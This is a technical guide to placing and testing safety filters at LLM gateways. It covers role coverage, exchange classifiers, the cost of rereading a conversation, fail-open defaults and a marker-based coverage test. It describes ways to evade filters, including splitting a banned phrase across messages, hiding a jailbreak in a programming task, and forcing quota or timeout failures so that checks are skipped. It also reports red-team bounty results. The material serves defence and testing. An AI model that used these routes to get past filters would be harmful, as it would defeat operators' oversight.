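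The gateway also has to rebuild the request correctly when a filter masks text. If the filter replaces an email address with a placeholder, the gateway has to put the placeholder where the address was. LiteLLM rejects a Responses API request with an error if the filter's list of rewritten texts doesn't match the original list, rather than sending the address unmasked.

Finally, the filter checks the response in every mode the client can request, joining streamed fragments and any prefill before checking them. In NeuralTrust's integration, the operator lists the checks that run before the model call separately from those that run after it, so leaving out the second list turns off output checking. In its default streaming mode, text may reach the client before it is checked. Another mode holds back the whole reply until the check finishes, but it works only with Chat Completions.

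### Judging a reply together with its request

The pseudocode gives the filter the earlier parts as context because some replies look harmless alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier filters could miss such replies. One classifier read the request and another read only the reply, so attackers could get the model to answer in terms that made sense only alongside the request.

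Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It reads the request, then evaluates each new part of the reply together with the conversation so far. To compare the systems, Anthropic offered bounties to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

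| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

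The exchange classifier had roughly half the older system's rate of vulnerabilities, but the difference could be luck. It had two in 226,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older rate. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected. This is stronger evidence, although the newer systems also differ in their underlying models, and Anthropic changed the questions and bounties over time.

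The systems in the last two rows read all traffic without using much compute. A lightweight first stage checks everything and sends anything suspicious to a better classifier. Since the first stage only escalates, it can raise many false alarms without blocking anyone. It escalated about 10% of traffic in the third system and about 5.5% in the fourth, where it was a linear probe on the model's own activations.

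The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Only providers and organisations that host their own models can access activations, but a gateway in front of a commercial API can use the same two-stage design with two ordinary classifiers.

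No participant in the bounty programme found a single attack that made either two-stage system answer all eight questions in comparable detail. Experts outside the programme found such attacks on the version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. The classifiers cover only weapons topics, so the results don't show whether reading the whole exchange helps to detect prompt injections.

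A gateway filter may have to match each reply to its request itself. LiteLLM, for example, sends the message list and tool definitions only with the request, so its output check receives the reply without the conversation. LiteLLM also sends an identifier for each model call. If the identifier is the same in both checks, the filter can store the request under it and look it up when the reply arrives.

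### What filters catch when they receive the text

Checking every role is useful only if the filter recognises harmful content. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six filters with seven models. Five of the filters checked both the request and the reply, while GradSafe checked only the request. The test set had 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on the same topics. The table shows the results without any jailbreak.

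| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 (a general reasoning model) | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |

The times come from a separate test with a multi-turn jailbreak. The paper's text gives them in milliseconds and its table gives them in seconds. Seconds is probably correct, because o3 is unlikely to finish its reasoning in 7 milliseconds.

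Xin and colleagues then disguised the harmful requests with ten known jailbreak methods and found that at least one filter could detect nearly all of these methods. Prompt Guard's results are weak evidence for this claim because it also flagged every harmless request. The results for o3 are stronger evidence. In most tests, fewer than 5% of the disguised requests got past o3 at both stages, though it also flagged one harmless request in seven.

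The study gives good evidence for checking both requests and replies. One jailbreak hides the request inside a programming task. When Xin and colleagues used it on GPT-4o, Llama Guard flagged only 39% of the requests but 85% of the replies, and 13% of the attempts got past both checks. The true failure rate is probably lower, because attempts the model refused also count as getting past the filter.

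All the models in the study are old and none of them used tools, so its results can't predict how these filters handle tool results, where guard models did far worse in other tests. A filter that receives the full text can also be fooled by it. *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025) showed this with a filter that used a language model as its judge.

### The cost of rereading a conversation

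A filter that checks each complete request rereads the old messages every time. If each of *n* turns adds *s* tokens, the filter reads

*s* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *s* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens in total. For 20 turns of 500 tokens, that is 105,000 tokens, while reading only the new text takes 10,000. The ratio is (*n* + 1) / 2, so it grows with the length of the conversation. After 100 turns, the full check has read about 50 times as much.

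A long system prompt increases the difference. If the prompt and tool definitions total 2,000 tokens, the full check reads 145,000 tokens over 20 turns, compared with 12,000 if the filter reads each text once.

Caching verdicts, as LiteLLM does with hashes, brings the overhead close to the lower figure. A stored verdict is valid only for the same text under the same rules, so if an operator bans a new word, earlier verdicts no longer count. The cache should store the rule version, role and source with each verdict. Without the role and source, text that passed under a lenient limit for system prompts could later return as a tool result without a new check.

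A filter that caches a verdict for each message can miss meaning spread over several messages, even if every verdict is correct. Suppose the banned phrase is "orange marmalade". One message contains an instruction to remember the word "orange", and the next contains an instruction to add "marmalade". Each message passes on its own, but the filter never checks the two together. A harmful request can also develop across messages without any banned phrase.

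There are compromises between the two extremes. The table uses the same 20 turns of 500 tokens.

| What the filter reads at each turn | Total tokens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 105,000 | Nothing for lack of text |
| The last four turns | 37,000 | Meaning spread over more than four turns |
| The new text, and the whole conversation every fifth turn | 33,000 | Spread-out meaning, for up to four turns |
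| The new text only | 10,000 | Meaning spread over any two turns |

Xin and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged about 95% of the requests from a jailbreak that escalates gradually over several messages. They attribute this to the final conversation still being recognisably harmful. They didn't test the messages one at a time, so the study doesn't show how much the conversation history contributed.

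Prompt caching is often the better way to save money with a guard model. The server keeps the model's internal computations for text it has already processed, so the model can judge new text in full context without reprocessing the old text. Cunningham and colleagues credit this technique with making it feasible to check a reply continuously as it grows. Caching works only while the beginning of the text stays the same, and the guard model must run on a server that supports it. Regular expressions take so little compute that they can scan everything.

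### False blocks and delay

Scanning every role produces more false blocks, especially from system prompts. One solution is to let system prompts skip the check if their exact text has been approved. A person reviews the prompt, the gateway stores its hash, and any prompt with a different hash gets the normal check. The system role itself isn't exempt, so a client can't avoid the check by writing a new system prompt. Inserting a date or user name into an approved prompt changes its hash, so that text should go in a separate message that the filter can check normally.

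How often users notice false blocks depends on the subject. Anthropic's latest classifiers refused 0.05% of production requests. The filters that Xin and colleagues tested flagged at least 5% of harmless requests, but those requests were on sensitive topics, such as the history of bomb technology. A service for history teachers would see more false blocks than one for recipes. NeuralTrust advises operators to start by recording the filter's verdicts without enforcing them, so they can measure the false-block rate on their own traffic.

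The delay depends mostly on the filter. Llama Guard's 0.03 seconds are hard to notice, while a reasoning model that takes 7 seconds is practical only for suspicious cases or consequential actions. Operators should also look at the worst case. MuleSoft waits up to 5 seconds for Bedrock by default, and the operator can raise this to 30. LiteLLM can repeat a check that timed out, with a maximum wait of

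timeout × (retries + 1).

With a 5-second timeout and five retries, the most LiteLLM allows, a user could wait 30 seconds before getting an error.

### When the filter fails

A filter that runs as a separate service will sometimes be unavailable, and the gateway must then either block the traffic or let it through unchecked. Products differ in their defaults and in which failures their settings cover.

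| Product | Default when the filter fails | What failing open covers |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's interface for outside filters | Blocks | Either an unreachable filter only or any error, depending on the setting |
| MuleSoft's policy for Bedrock | Blocks with a 503 error | Failed or timed-out calls to Bedrock |
| TrueFoundry, as of late 2025 | Lets the request through | Timeouts, server errors and network problems |
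| NeuralTrust's filter for LiteLLM | Depends on the fail_open setting | Every response except a normal one, including login errors and exceeded quotas |

If an access key expires or the company exceeds its quota (the last row), NeuralTrust's filter rejects every check, and with fail_open on, the gateway lets all traffic through until someone notices. A client who can send enough requests might exceed the quota on purpose. Very long inputs could have a similar effect by making a filter time out. Because clients could cause these failures deliberately, operators can't reliably estimate the risk from the filter's normal uptime.

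Blocking is the better default wherever clients are untrusted or the model can take actions. However, when an output check fails, blocking replaces a finished reply with an error after the operator has paid for the reply. LiteLLM recommends letting traffic through only when availability matters more than security, and it logs each bypass at its highest severity level so that operators can set up an alert. As a compromise, operators can keep a simpler filter, such as a list of patterns, on the gateway and use it whenever the main one is down.

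### Client library, gateway or provider

Complete mediation also requires that no traffic bypasses the check. An operator can run the check in the library that the application uses to call the model, at a gateway, or at the provider, and traffic can bypass each of these in a different way.

| Place | What it can check | How traffic can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Client library | Everything the application sends and receives, plus local tool actions | Someone who controls the computer removes the library, or a program doesn't use it |
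| Gateway | Every request and response routed through it | A program with a provider key calls the provider directly |
| Provider | The same traffic, plus hidden reasoning, activations and the provider's own system messages | The application uses another provider or a self-hosted model |

NeuralTrust acknowledges that traffic sent directly to a provider bypasses its integration. The usual solution is to keep the provider's keys only on the gateway, so that applications can't call the provider directly. A company using the gateway can also set its firewall to block connections to providers from every other machine. These measures prevent the company's own applications from skipping the check by accident, but they don't stop an employee from using a personal key on a home computer.

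A gateway also can't inspect actions on a developer's machine, such as a coding agent running a command. The result reaches the gateway only when the agent includes it in the next request, after the command has run. To stop the command, the client must check it immediately before running it.

The provider has the most complete view, but it enforces its own rules rather than the operator's. For most organisations, the best arrangement is to enforce shared rules at the gateway, check tool actions in the client and treat the provider's filter as an additional layer. A library on its own is enough only when it runs on a server the operator controls and every application uses it.

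### A coverage test

An operator can test coverage by placing one harmless marker in every position and comparing the results with a complete filter's expected results. The table extends Apache APISIX's phone number demonstration to the whole exchange. "Marmalade" works as a marker on a test system, but an invented word is better on a live one because users won't type it by chance.

| Where the marker is | Repeat for | Expected verdict |
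|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Every endpoint and response mode | Allow |
| System message or top-level system field | Every endpoint | Block |
| Latest user message | Every endpoint | Block |
| Earlier user message | Every endpoint | Block |
| Earlier assistant message | Every endpoint | Block |
| Final assistant message (prefill) | Every endpoint | Block |
| Tool definition, including parameter descriptions | Every endpoint | Block |
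| Arguments of an earlier tool call | Every endpoint | Block |
| Tool result, as plain text and inside nested JSON | Every endpoint | Block |
| Attached file or image | Every endpoint | Block |
| Schema for the reply | Every endpoint | Block |
| Nowhere, but one message has an invented role such as "narrator" | Every endpoint | Block |
| Text of the reply | Every endpoint, streamed and unstreamed | Block before the client receives the word |
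| Structured field in the reply | Every endpoint, streamed and unstreamed | Block before the client receives the word |
| Arguments of a new tool call | Every endpoint, streamed and unstreamed | Block before the tool runs |
| Nowhere, with the filter switched off | Every endpoint | Block |

With three chat endpoints, the ten positions in the request give 30 marker tests, and the three in the reply give another 18. A script can run them all in a few minutes. Some endpoints lack some of these positions, and the operator should turn off any unused endpoint instead of testing it.

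To test whether the filter checks replies, the operator needs a request that gets the model to write the marker but doesn't contain it, since otherwise the filter blocks the request. Asking the model to join "marma" and "lade" works. The operator should first confirm, with the filter off, that the model writes the word, because if it declines or misspells the word, a missing filter would look effective.

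The test also has to show that the filter blocked the request. APISIX returns a 400 error for banned content, but newer Claude models return the same code for any prefill. The error message or the filter's log can show which one rejected the request. Tests that expect "allow" are just as important, because a filter that blocks everything would pass all the others.

A perfect result in the coverage test applies only to the positions and versions tested. Anderson made a similar point in 1972 about "tiger teams", which tested commercial computer systems, including some modified for better security, by trying to break into them. Every known attempt had succeeded, but Anderson pointed out that a failed attempt wouldn't prove a system secure, since the team might have missed a flaw. The operator should rerun the coverage test after every gateway upgrade and whenever someone adds a model, a tool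 or an endpoint.
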